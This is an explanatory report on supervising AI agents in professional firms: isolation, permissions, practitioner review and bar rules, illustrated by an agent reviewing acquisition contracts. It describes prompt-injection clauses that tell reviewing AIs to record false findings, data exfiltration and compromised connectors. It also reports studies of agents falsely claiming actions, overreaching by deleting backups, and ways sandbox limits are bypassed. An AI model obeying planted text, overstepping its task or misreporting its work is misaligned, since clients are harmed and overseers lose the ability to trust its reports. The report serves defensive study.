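# Controlling AI agents in professional services: isolated environments, permissions and supervision by practitioners

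## What an AI agent does in a professional firm and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using software tools. Law firms, auditors, tax and financial advisers and consultancies now give agents work that junior staff used to do, such as sorting documents, extracting clauses or figures and drafting reports. To do this work, an agent needs access to client files and the firm's systems, where it can often change records and send messages as well as read. A firm can limit what the agent does there in three ways: by running it in an isolated environment, by restricting its permissions, and by having a qualified person approve its actions and review its work.

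### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. An agent program around the model gives it the user's goal and a list of tools, with a description of each. The model replies with a tool call, which is one request to a piece of software, such as to read a file, run a command or send an email. The program executes the call and adds the result to the text the model has already seen. The model then reads all of that text and picks its next call. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents in simulated business systems and allowed up to 300 calls per run.

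In ordinary software, a programmer fixes the sequence of operations in code and keeps it separate from the data. An AI agent works out its sequence while it runs, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, and it does so from a text that mixes instructions with retrieved documents. This makes agents good at untidy work, since a failed search can lead to a better one. It also means that the person who sets the goal has not seen the steps the agent will take.

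Many of the tools belong to other companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that lets agents discover and call these tools. For example, the maker of a document store runs an MCP server. The agent program connects to that server, receives a list of its tools and passes the list to the model. According to Anthropic's deployment guide *Claude for the legal industry*, a model connected this way queries the provider's system directly instead of working from an uploaded copy.

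With a chatbot, a person reads the text before anything happens. Walker, in *Governing agentic AI in legal practice*, uses the example of a bad contract clause to show how an agent differs. If a model only drafts the clause, a lawyer sees it before the client does, but if an agent also updates the contract and emails it to the client, the mistake takes effect before anyone at the firm has read it. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between its products, saying that lawyers ask Claude Chat questions but give Claude Cowork a whole project, which may run for hours, and then review the result.

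Such agents are commercially available. The legal AI company Harvey announced more than 500 ready-made agents in *Built by Lawyers, Tailored by You* (2026). Its rival Legora advertises an agent that reviews a counterparty's mark-up overnight and prepares a reply by morning, as FrenchWeb's *Legal AI is dead* reports. In May 2026, Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which links Cowork to 20 legal and office platforms, according to Mondaq's *One Engine, Configured A Thousand Different Ways*. Legal Cheek's *Addleshaws and Fieldfisher pick rival legal AI giants Harvey and Legora* (2026) reports that A&O Shearman and Slaughter and May have agreements with Harvey, Linklaters uses Legora, and Freshfields works with Anthropic.

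The big audit networks have put agents into their own platforms. Deloitte's agents extract data, draft documentation and propose preliminary conclusions for professionals to review (Deloitte, 2026). EY has added agents to its global audit platform, according to The Paypers' *EY rolls out agentic AI in global and MENA audit practice*. KPMG (2026) reported in November 2026 that about 500 of its audit teams worldwide were using such agents.

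### An agent reviews 400 contracts

Suppose a law firm acts for a company that wants to buy another company, the target. The seller has put 400 contracts in a virtual data room, an online document store open to the buyer's advisers. An associate at the firm tells an agent to find every change-of-control clause, write a report and send it to a named contact at the client. A change-of-control clause gives the other party to a contract a right when the company changes owner, often the right to end the contract or withhold consent. If the target's largest customer has such a right, the buyer may be paying for revenue that disappears soon after closing. The partner in charge of the deal is the practitioner, the qualified professional who is responsible for the work.

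The agent lists the files and copies them to a working folder. Some are scans, so it runs text recognition on them. It writes a script that searches all 400 texts for wording about ownership, transfer and consent, runs it, reads the passages it finds, and widens the search when one contract turns out to use unusual language. Then it fills a table with the clause, the page and the likely consequence for each contract, drafts the report, saves it, looks up the contact's address and sends the email. On the way it touches:

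- the data room, whose contents the seller chooses;
- the firm's document-management system, such as iManage or NetDocuments, which holds the files of other clients too, usually by matter (one piece of work for one client);
- the firm's templates and clause library;
- the computer that runs the script, with whatever files and network connections it has;
- the model provider's service, which receives the text that the agent reads;
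- the address book and the email system.

The example is close to existing practice. Anthropic's guide suggests almost the same task for Cowork, without the email at the end. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven et al., 2026) describes LEXI, a system that the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS developed with the German law firm GÖRG. LEXI sorts data-room documents into 72 types, extracts answers with supporting passages and page numbers, and drafts report entries from the findings that lawyers have confirmed. Its designers fixed the order of the stages. Lawyers check the output of the first two stages before it goes further, assign the risk ratings and settle the final wording. The agent in the example chooses its own steps and sends the report itself, which leaves much more room for error.

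### Four sources of harm

**The user** can cause harm by mistake or on purpose. The associate mistakenly picks someone at the seller's law firm from the address book. The agent follows the instruction, and the seller learns which contracts worry the buyer just before the two sides negotiate the price. An employee who wants to trade on news of the deal could also ask the agent to collect the relevant papers. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for staging attacks on agents, includes malicious users in its law-firm scenarios, where an agent can access litigation strategy and settlement terms and can file court documents or issue payments.

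**The agent's own error or overreach.** The simplest error is missing a clause, as when the agent's script searches for "change of control" but the contract refers to a transfer of more than half the shares. The client then buys the company without knowing that its main supplier can end the contract.

Sorting mistakes can have the same effect. In LEXI, the document type determines which questions the model gets, so the model may never get the question about control for a misfiled contract. On two small data rooms, with 149 documents in all, the best configuration that Hübers and colleagues tried ranked the correct type first for 98.1% and 95.2% of documents. At those rates, between eight and nineteen of the 400 contracts would start with the wrong type, though two data rooms are weak evidence of how the system would perform on another. The smallest model, without extended reasoning, ranked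 the correct type first for only 66.5% of documents in the first data room. Errors can also affect work after the deal is over. Walker warns that one superseded clause in a firm's precedent bank can spread through dozens of matters if an agent relies on it.

An agent may also misreport its own work. For example, it might report that it reviewed all 400 contracts when 30 of the scans would not open. Sadon and colleagues found false claims about actions or records in 290 of 2,304 answered runs. Typically, a system had refused a change and the agent then told someone that the change had gone through. Violations of some kind occurred in 40% of the runs, and in 22 to 24% for the four best models. Sadon and colleagues built a temptation into each task, so these figures don't predict how often agents fail in ordinary office work, but they do show that current models still fail in this way.

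An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what its user asked for, with no attacker involved. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, treat this as a problem of authorisation, because an agent can finish the task competently and still do damage. They asked four coding agents to tidy a folder, and three deleted the only backup of a set of live passwords along with the rubbish. They also cite two real cases of coding agents destroying company data, at Replit in 2025 and at PocketOS in 2026.

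*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as making an unrequested phone call, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a trip budget. In the data room, action overreach could be emailing the target's landlord to ask whether it would consent to a new owner. The email would reveal a secret acquisition, and the client might lose the deal. Data overreach could be reading the firm's old files on the seller for useful background.

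Overreach looks mild on average. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) gave three recent coding models average scores between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and roughly seven in ten sessions got the lowest score. A firm has to worry about the other sessions. The wording of the task also matters. When Qu and colleagues removed the passage stating what the user had authorised, the share of runs with overreach in Claude Code rose from zero to 17.1%. Newer models have since replaced the ones Qu and colleagues tested.

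**Prompt injection** is text in a document, web page or message that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The model receives the associate's request and the 400 contracts as one body of text, and it can mistake a line in a contract for part of the request. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, call the injection direct when the user is the attacker and indirect when the attacker supplies material that the agent processes. Lawyers are vulnerable to indirect injection. The opposing party drafts the contracts and produces the documents that the lawyers' agents read, as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes.

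Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, wrote clauses of the sort that a counterparty might slip into a contract. In one, the parties agree that any AI system reviewing the contract shall record that it contains no service-level commitments. Another contains no instruction, only a statement that lawyers for both sides have checked and found no such commitments. If a clause like these referred to "change of control" instead, the agent's table might show "none" beside the target's most valuable contract. The client could then pay full price for the target without knowing that the other party to that contract can end it after the acquisition.

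Such clauses can be detected with the right tool. Heimann and colleagues, who work for the contract-review company Ivo, tested eleven ready-made detectors and judged them all unusable. Some flagged more than 90% of clean contracts, and others missed nearly every attack. Two general-purpose models used in sequence, with the stronger one checking the cheaper one's alarms, caught 90% of the planted instructions in the company's own contracts without flagging a clean one. The researchers devised the attacks themselves and found few documented cases from practice, so it is unknown how often law firms encounter such clauses.

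A false statement can mislead an agent even when better evidence is available. In one task, Sadon and colleagues planted chat messages claiming that a closed support ticket had been reopened. The ticket system showed the correct status, yet 16 of the 19 models reported the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs.

Injected text can also make an agent send data out. Chhabra and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a mid-2025 exploit in which an email could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without any action by the user. In the example, a planted line could make the agent send its draft findings to an address the seller controls.

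**A compromised tool or supplier.** The firm reaches the data room through another company's MCP server, and an attacker gets malicious code into an update of that server. When the agent requests a contract, the server returns it and secretly sends a copy to the attacker. The client had signed a confidentiality agreement to see those contracts, and it now has to tell the seller that an outsider has the prices and terms.

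The agent's behaviour would not reveal this. MCP lets a provider label its tool as read-only, but a malicious tool can carry the same label. Add-ons are another route for attack, because the packaged workflows that Anthropic calls skills can include executable scripts. Zhou and Zhang describe a proposal for providers to sign each version of a tool's definition. Signing helps a firm recognise an impostor, but it helps much less if the attacker already has access to the provider's systems.

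### What each control can reach

The isolated environment, or sandbox, limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent's code can reach. In the example, the script would run in a sandbox that contains copies of the 400 contracts and little else. If a bug made the script delete files, the originals would be unaffected, and if the script tried to upload the copies to an unknown address, the connection would fail. But the sandbox would not control the email to the client, which leaves through the firm's mail system, or prevent a wrong legal conclusion.

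Permissions determine what the agent can do in systems outside the sandbox. To use each system, the agent or its program presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a service and carries that identity's access rights. The firm could let the agent read one data room, write to one matter's folder and email one person. Zhou and Zhang stress that having a tool available does not authorise an agent to use it, and that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. Permissions offer little protection against faults in work the agent is allowed to do, such as a false finding in a report it is authorised to write.

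The practitioner supervises the agent at two points. At an approval gate, the agent stops until a person allows or refuses a particular action, in this case sending the email. The practitioner also reviews the work itself, either afterwards or at the same sitting. A person can notice that the recipient works for the other side, or that the entry for a major supply contract is suspiciously blank. But people tire of approval requests, and a clause that the agent missed leaves no trace in the report, so the reviewer can find it only by going back to the contracts.

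The table assumes that the firm has set up each control with care.

| Harm in the example | Isolated environment | Permissions | Approval and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user names the wrong recipient | Does not touch | Can stop | Can stop |
| The agent misses a clause | Does not touch | Does not touch | Can limit |
| Overreach: the script deletes files outside the task | Can stop | Can limit | Can limit |
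| Overreach: the agent emails the landlord | Does not touch | Can stop | Can stop |
| Planted text falsifies a finding | Does not touch | Does not touch | Can limit |
| Planted text makes the agent send documents out | Can limit | Can limit | Can limit |
| A compromised connector copies the contracts | Can limit | Can limit | Does not touch |

Approval does not help in the last row because the approver sees an ordinary request to read a contract. A sandbox helps there only if the connector runs inside it. Once the documents are on a supplier's own servers, the firm's only protection is to have limited how many it shared. Only the practitioner's close reading can protect the client from the missed clause and the falsified finding.

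## What professional rules require of the person in charge

If the agent's report misses a change-of-control clause, the client will hold the partner responsible, and the regulator may too. Professional rules bind people and firms, and do not allow a lawyer, auditor or adviser to pass that responsibility to software. Regulators wrote most of these rules long before agents existed and are still working out how a duty to supervise a junior colleague applies to a program that opens files and sends email. Lawyers have the most specific guidance, much of it American.

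### The American rules for lawyers

Each US state has its own conduct rules for lawyers, mostly based on the American Bar Association's (ABA) template, the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.1 requires competence, defined as the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. The ABA's commentary extends this to knowing the benefits and risks of relevant technology. A partner who doesn't realise that the agent can send email has a competence problem even if nothing has gone wrong. Rule 1.6 requires confidentiality, including reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information.

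Rule 5.1 requires partners to set up measures that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. It also requires a lawyer who directly supervises another to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer does so. This covers the partner's supervision of the associate who gave the agent its task. Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties for supervising nonlawyers, including paralegals and outside services such as a document-hosting company.

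Compliance depends largely on what is reasonable, so an error isn't automatically a breach. A partner who chose the agent carefully, restricted it and checked its report may have complied even if the client lost money, though the client could still sue for negligence. Sending the report unread may break Rule 1.1 even if the report is correct.

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, but they needn't become technical experts. They need the client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard line in the engagement letter isn't enough. Managers must set clear policies and train staff. How closely a lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion covers systems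 that produce content for a lawyer to use, but doesn't address systems that email the content to the client on their own.

### State guidance on agents

In August 2025, California's highest court directed the State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, to consider what guidance lawyers needed on agents. A working group reviewed the technology and watched live demonstrations of agents, according to Mohebbi and Brewer's *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (2026). The result is the State Bar's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its trustees approved in May 2026.

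Under the guidance, lawyers must not deploy an agent so that it can decide substantive legal questions, give legal advice, prepare and file pleadings or otherwise act for a client unless a lawyer meaningfully supervises and reviews its work. An agent may therefore draft the data-room report, as long as a lawyer properly reviews it before the client relies on it. The guidance doesn't define "meaningful", so a partner who skims a long report in five minutes can't be sure they have complied. The rule is firmer for court work, where a lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and must not let an AI system file documents or communicate with the court autonomously.

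The State Bar of California also expects lawyers to limit an agent's access to email, document systems and client files, partly because a badly configured agent can disclose information across matters. Lawyers must not let an agent send client information outside the firm on its own without appropriate safeguards and human review. Under this rule, a Californian associate could let the agent write the email in the worked example, but a person would have to review it before it was sent.

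It is less clear whether someone must look at every message, or whether reviewing the arrangement in advance is enough when, for example, the agent can email only one verified address. The prohibition is probably not meant to cover the contract text that the agent program sends to the model provider, although a literal reading would include it. The State Bar deals with that risk separately, by expecting lawyers to find out how a product stores, uses and discloses what they put into it.

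Junior lawyers in California also have a duty to use their own professional judgement about an agent, even when a supervising lawyer tells them to use it. The firm must follow any client instructions that restrict AI on the matter.

The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (Formal Opinion 2026-01) gives practical instructions for using both generative and agentic tools. Under the opinion, firms should write down which tasks an agent may do alone, audit its activity logs regularly, and ask the supplier about safeguards and audit trails before deployment. They shouldn't use an agent on a client matter without a documented checkpoint where a person reviews its work before any action.

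The Alabama State Bar gives emails, filings and calendar entries as examples of actions, which suggests that "any action" means any step with an effect beyond the agent's working folder. It can hardly mean every tool call, because the agent in the example opens 400 contracts, and a lawyer who had to approve each opening would save little work. On that reading, the firm needs a checkpoint before the agent emails the client or changes the firm's records, but not before it opens each contract.

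The same document reprints ten "commandments" that the lawyer Steven Cordero proposed building into legal agents. The first is that an agent shall accept prompts only from the attorney. Current models can't guarantee this, because they are vulnerable to prompt injection. Cordero accepts that such principles won't ensure compliance on their own, and the State Bar considers a lawyer's oversight critical whatever principles an agent's maker builds in.

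The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), Formal Opinion 2026-208, concerns chatbots that law firms use for marketing and to take details from potential clients. Lawyers may use them, with qualifications. The State Bar gives the example of an agent meant to turn a visitor into a client, which decides that sending an engagement letter would help. The visitor could then reasonably believe that the firm represents them, and in Oregon a lawyer-client relationship depends on the client's reasonable belief. The State Bar considers it prudent to require a lawyer's approval for a chatbot's autonomous actions. A deal team could follow this advice too, since it doesn't depend on the agent dealing with new clients.

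Florida may go further. A proposed advisory opinion would bar agents from taking depositions, negotiating claims, or doing anything that calls for the lawyer's own judgement, according to *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026). Lawyers would also tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program or when an agent is recording a conversation. In early December 2026 the proposal awaited a committee vote, with a final vote likely in the spring.

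If Florida adopts the ban on work that calls for judgement, its effect will depend largely on how broadly lawyers read it. Finding a change-of-control clause is mostly a search, but the agent's table also has a column for the likely consequence, and working out whether a customer would use the clause takes judgement.

All of these documents interpret conduct rules rather than replace them. California is the furthest along in changing the rules' official comments. One change in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would treat exposing client information to an AI tool as revealing it, if the exposure creates a substantial risk that the information will be used in a way that conflicts with the duty of confidentiality. A second round of public comment closed on 6 August 2026. Mohebbi and Brewer note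 that any change would need the California Supreme Court's approval.

### The dispute over Rule 5.3

The state bars agree that lawyers must supervise what an agent does, but disagree about which rule requires it. Rule 5.3, which covers nonlawyers, refers to a "person's" conduct, and an agent isn't a person.

The Alabama State Bar considers AI "best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant". A lawyer supervises it much as they would a paralegal, and reviews its drafts as substantively as a first-year associate's.

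Oregon's position is less clear. The Oregon State Bar applies Rule 5.3 to companies that provide chatbots, but it also relies on the rule when it advises lawyers to approve an agent's own actions, which looks much more like supervising the agent. *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, an article on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, NWSidebar, is therefore only partly right to read the opinion as applying the rule to the provider without treating the agent as an assistant.

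California treats the duty to supervise AI as part of competence. In a footnote to its guidance, the State Bar's committee notes that competence requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents". Its proposed comment to Rule 5.3 is consistent with this, because it would require lawyers to instruct and supervise nonlawyer assistants in their use of AI, which treats AI as a tool the assistant uses.

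Other bars take positions in between. The North Carolina State Bar's *2024 Formal Ethics Opinion 1* (2024) places AI on a spectrum between ordinary office software and nonlawyer staff. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October 2026, cover automated systems, nonlawyers and vendors in one guideline and agents in a separate one.

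If the agent picks the wrong address and emails its report to the seller's lawyers, what the partner or firm should have done depends on which duty applies. If the agent counts as an assistant, the partner should have given it proper instructions and checked its work. If the firm is supervising a supplier, it should have looked into the supplier's credentials, security policies, hiring practices and confidentiality terms. The Oregon State Bar would also have lawyers look at the other companies whose software the product relies on. If the duty is one of competence, the partner should have understood when the agent could act without prompting, what data it could reach and which safeguards would prevent a mistake.

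Checking the supplier helps most against a compromised connector, but a reputable supplier's agent can still email the wrong person. Treating the agent as an assistant means a lawyer reviews its work, but habits learned from supervising juniors don't suit an agent well. An agent may not report that it couldn't open 30 scans, as a trainee normally would, and it may mistake a line in the seller's contract for an order from the partner, which no trainee would do. The competence reading handles these differences best, because under it the lawyer has to learn how the system fails. That is difficult for a partner whose expertise is in mergers, and the State Bar of California suggests that lawyers may need to consult IT or security specialists about confidentiality.

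The choice of rule could also affect discipline. Rule 5.3 makes a lawyer responsible for a nonlawyer's misconduct in limited circumstances, such as when the lawyer ordered it, or when a supervising lawyer knew of it in time to prevent the harm and did nothing. If the agent is only a tool, a confidential email it sends to the wrong person is the lawyer's own disclosure. The difference is probably small in practice, because the duty of confidentiality also depends on reasonable efforts, and Alabama, California and Oregon all hold the lawyer responsible for the finished work. A firm with offices in several states would be wise to investigate the supplier, review the agent's work and learn how the system behaves, whichever rule its home state prefers.

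### Whether a familiar tool needs less checking

The ABA's Opinion 512 does accept that a tool designed for legal work may need less independent verification, particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. In an example very close to the data room, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared the summaries with the contracts and found them accurate.

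This applies only partly to agents. For any tool, a test on typed supply contracts is poor evidence of how it will handle scanned leases. An agent also chooses its steps again each time, so a good result in March is weaker evidence of how it will perform in April than it would be for a system with fixed stages, such as LEXI.

The model underlying an agent usually stays the same from one task to the next until the provider updates or replaces it. The Alabama and Oregon documents describe agents as learning while they work, which is misleading for most current products. California more usefully advises lawyers to reassess a system periodically, because of such updates, and when they use it for new legal tasks.

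The state texts look stricter than Opinion 512 on review. Alabama's checklist asks lawyers to confirm that they have personally reviewed all AI-generated content and verified every factual assertion in it. California lawyers must review and approve all outputs. But a lawyer who reads only the report won't find a clause the agent missed, and the test in Opinion 512 is relevant to the contracts marked "none". Lawyers can cautiously reconcile the texts by reviewing everything the agent wrote and comparing enough of it with the original contracts to justify relying on the rest.

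The partner still needs to be just as careful with the email, because the agent's record of accurate summaries is no evidence that it has picked the right address.

### Audit, tax and financial advice

Rules in other professions also assume that the practitioner is supervising people. Auditors of US public companies follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under its standard AS 1201, the engagement partner, who is in charge of the audit, must make sure team members know what their procedures are meant to achieve. The partner and other supervisors then check that the team carried out and documented the work, that the work met its objectives, and that the results support the conclusions. How much supervision a person needs depends partly on the risk of a material misstatement and on that person's knowledge and skill.

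An agent doesn't fit the standard's description of a team member. The safest reading is that the partner supervises the auditor who uses the agent, and that this auditor is responsible for the result.

The PCAOB's documentation standard, AS 1215, may be harder for an agent's work to meet. An experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement must be able to understand from the file what procedures the team performed, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also identify who did the work and who reviewed it. If an agent extracts figures from 2,000 invoices and the team keeps only the totals, a later reviewer can't reconstruct how the agent arrived at them.

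The UK's standard on managing an audit, ISA (UK) 220, makes the engagement partner responsible for directing, supervising and reviewing the team's work. Its guidance lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output despite reasons for doubt, among the threats to an auditor's scepticism. In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on AI in audit, with an illustrative example and advice on documentation. In a review published at the same time, the FRC found that the six largest audit firms weren't formally measuring how automated tools affected audit quality.

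The US Treasury Department's Circular 230 requires tax practitioners who deal with the Internal Revenue Service to exercise due diligence in preparing returns and other documents. A practitioner who relies on another person's work is presumed to have done so if they took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. The presumption covers work by a "person", so a practitioner who relies on an AI agent can't safely count on it and would do better to have direct evidence of checking the figures.

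The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system, with written procedures, reasonably designed to make its staff comply with securities law and FINRA's rules. In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024), FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI, including tools from outside suppliers, as they do to other technology.

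FINRA then addressed agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. The risks it lists include agents that act without a person's approval or exceed the authority their user intended, and multi-step decisions that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider monitoring what agents can access, deciding where a person should be involved, and recording what agents do. The report is not a new rule, but a brokerage firm that ignored it would find it harder to argue that its supervision was reasonable.

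### England and Wales, and the EU AI Act

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors in England and Wales through broad standards. Solicitors must provide a competent service and keep clients' affairs confidential. Supervisors remain accountable for work done through others, and firms must have an effective system for supervising clients' matters. This last duty applies to the matter itself, so it covers an agent's work whether or not the agent counts as an assistant.

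The SRA applied its standards to a firm built around AI in May 2025, when it authorised Garfield.Law, which helps clients recover small debts through the courts. Named solicitors are accountable for the system's output, the client has to approve each step, and the system can't propose case law.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to competent people.

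The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some legal work. It covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. A law firm's contract review for a buyer isn't on the list, and neither is ordinary audit or tax work. A professional firm could still come under these provisions if it uses AI for other purposes, such as screening job applicants or assessing individuals' creditworthiness.

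The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### What the firm must be able to show

These rules leave firms to choose their own software and settings. What matters is the evidence a firm could produce if the client complained or a regulator asked. For the review of the 400 contracts, a careful firm would be able to show:

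- that the partner knew, before the work began, what the agent could read, change and send, and when it could act without asking;
- a written list of what the agent could do alone, such as searching and drafting, and what it had to leave to a lawyer, such as assessing the risk to the deal;
- what the firm found out about the supplier, including who else receives the contract text and whether anyone trains models on it, along with the client's consent where the rules require it;
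- the settings that confined the agent to this data room and this matter's folder;
- who approved the email to the client, and that they saw the recipient and the attachment first;
- who reviewed the report, which contracts they compared it with (including some in which the agent found nothing), and what they corrected;
- a log of the agent's actions, and the name of the person who checked it.

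## Running the agent in an isolated environment

To search the 400 contracts, the agent writes a small program and runs it. On the associate's laptop, that program would normally have all of the associate's access, including other clients' files, saved passwords and the firm's network. An isolated environment gives it access only to files and connections the firm has chosen in advance. These limits apply whether the agent makes a mistake or follows an instruction someone planted in a contract. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, recommends setting such limits before relying on the model's training, because training changes only what a model tends to do.

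### Four kinds of isolation

To open a file or send data, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kinds of isolation differ mainly in which kernel handles these requests and how much it allows.

A process sandbox runs the program on the ordinary operating system but has the kernel restrict what it can do. On macOS, the agent program uses Seatbelt to give the kernel a set of rules before the search script starts, for example that the script may write only in the working folder. Each time the script tries to open a file, the kernel checks the rules and returns an error if they forbid it. On Linux, bubblewrap builds a private view of the computer that contains only certain folders, and the script can't open a folder outside it. Any program the script starts inherits the same limits. The script can break out only through a flaw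 in the kernel, which it still contacts directly, but a rule that allows too much is a more likely failure.

A container packages a program with its own files and system libraries, so from the inside it looks like a separate computer. It relies on the same Linux features as bubblewrap, with added limits on memory and processor time. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose the machine and every other container on it. This matters most on a server that handles several customers' work. Careless settings can do as much harm. If someone connects the machine's whole disk to a container, the code inside can reach the machine's files without exploiting any flaw.

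gVisor, developed by Google, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. When the script asks to open a contract, gVisor intercepts the system call and answers it with its own code, and it makes only a restricted set of requests to the real kernel. An attacker would normally need a flaw in gVisor and then another in the part of the real kernel that gVisor still uses. Intercepting calls takes time, so a script that opens thousands of small files runs more slowly. Some programs also need kernel features that gVisor lacks.

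A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the hypervisor uses processor features to keep the simulated computer's memory separate from the real one's. Someone who gains full control of the virtual machine still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the simulated disk and network devices to reach the real computer. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, which compares ways to isolate its coding agent, rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. The drawback is having to start a whole operating system and reserve memory for it.

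| Kind | What an escape would take | Speed | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | A flaw in the computer's kernel, or a rule that allows too much | Starts almost at once, with little slowdown | Uses the programs already on the computer; the rules need care |
| Container | A flaw in the shared kernel, or careless settings | Starts quickly and runs at close to normal speed | Easy to copy between machines; someone has to maintain the package |
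| gVisor | Usually a flaw in gVisor and another in the real kernel | Slower when a program makes many system calls | Works with ordinary containers, but some programs fail |
| Virtual machine | A flaw in the hypervisor or the simulated devices | Slowest to start, and takes a share of memory | Runs almost any software; needs its own updates |

None of these protects the files that the firm puts inside, or keeps the contract text from the model provider.

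### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic chose a different kind of isolation for each of its main products. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so the design mostly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another.

Claude Code, the coding agent, works on the user's machine. At first it could read files freely but had to request approval before it changed one, ran a command or used the network. Users soon paid less attention to these requests, and Anthropic added a process sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands in the sandbox can write only to the working folder by default, and they need approval for each new network address. They can still read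 almost the whole computer, including files where other programs keep credentials. An agent working on the acquisition could read another client's documents on the same disk unless the firm adds a rule against it.

This sandbox covers only commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside it, as do MCP servers. By default, if a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside, and if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and continues without one. Administrators can turn off both defaults. The sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, so a firm with Windows laptops would need Microsoft's Linux subsystem, a container or a virtual machine.

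Claude Cowork is for people who aren't programmers. Anthropic argues that a developer may be able to judge whether a command is safe, but an office worker can't be expected to, and so needs a boundary that is always on. The original desktop version ran in a virtual machine, using Apple's hypervisor on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. Only the folder the user had selected and a settings folder were visible inside it. Credentials stayed outside, in the computer's own password store.

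The security company Pluto Security examined an earlier desktop version in *Inside Claude Cowork* and found that the virtual machine used four processor cores and 4 GB of memory, and that each start wiped the session's disk. Its main service had full administrator rights inside the virtual machine, with several protections switched off. Anthropic says it deliberately kept the inner protections light and relied on the outer ones. The design therefore depends on the virtual machine's own boundary to contain the agent.

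### Why Cowork's agent loop left the virtual machine

In the original design, the agent loop, which passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls, ran inside the virtual machine with everything else, and nothing outside could exempt it from the machine's restrictions. Claude Code is weaker in this respect because a process outside its sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injected instruction or a careless click can therefore let a command run outside the sandbox.

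Under the stricter design, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the user's computer and left code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because they were harder to audit there and partly because some need programs on the user's computer, such as a database.

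Anthropic describes the effect on security as minimal, because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs, such as the script that searches the contracts. But Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* lists other work that a local session now does directly on the device, including reading and writing files in connected folders. Anthropic's own permission software limits that work, and if that software has a bug, the hypervisor no longer contains the damage. There is reason for caution, because other software that Anthropic wrote has failed, including a network filter that let an attacker receive a user's files. Its hypervisors and other standard components held up.

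The design has since changed again. On 7 July, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (2026) reported Cowork's expansion, which Notebookcheck described as a shift to running on Anthropic's servers by default, starting with Max subscribers. Anthropic's pages confirm the new default, but not for all customers. According to *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, cloud sessions are on by default for Team customers but off for Enterprise customers until an owner enables them.

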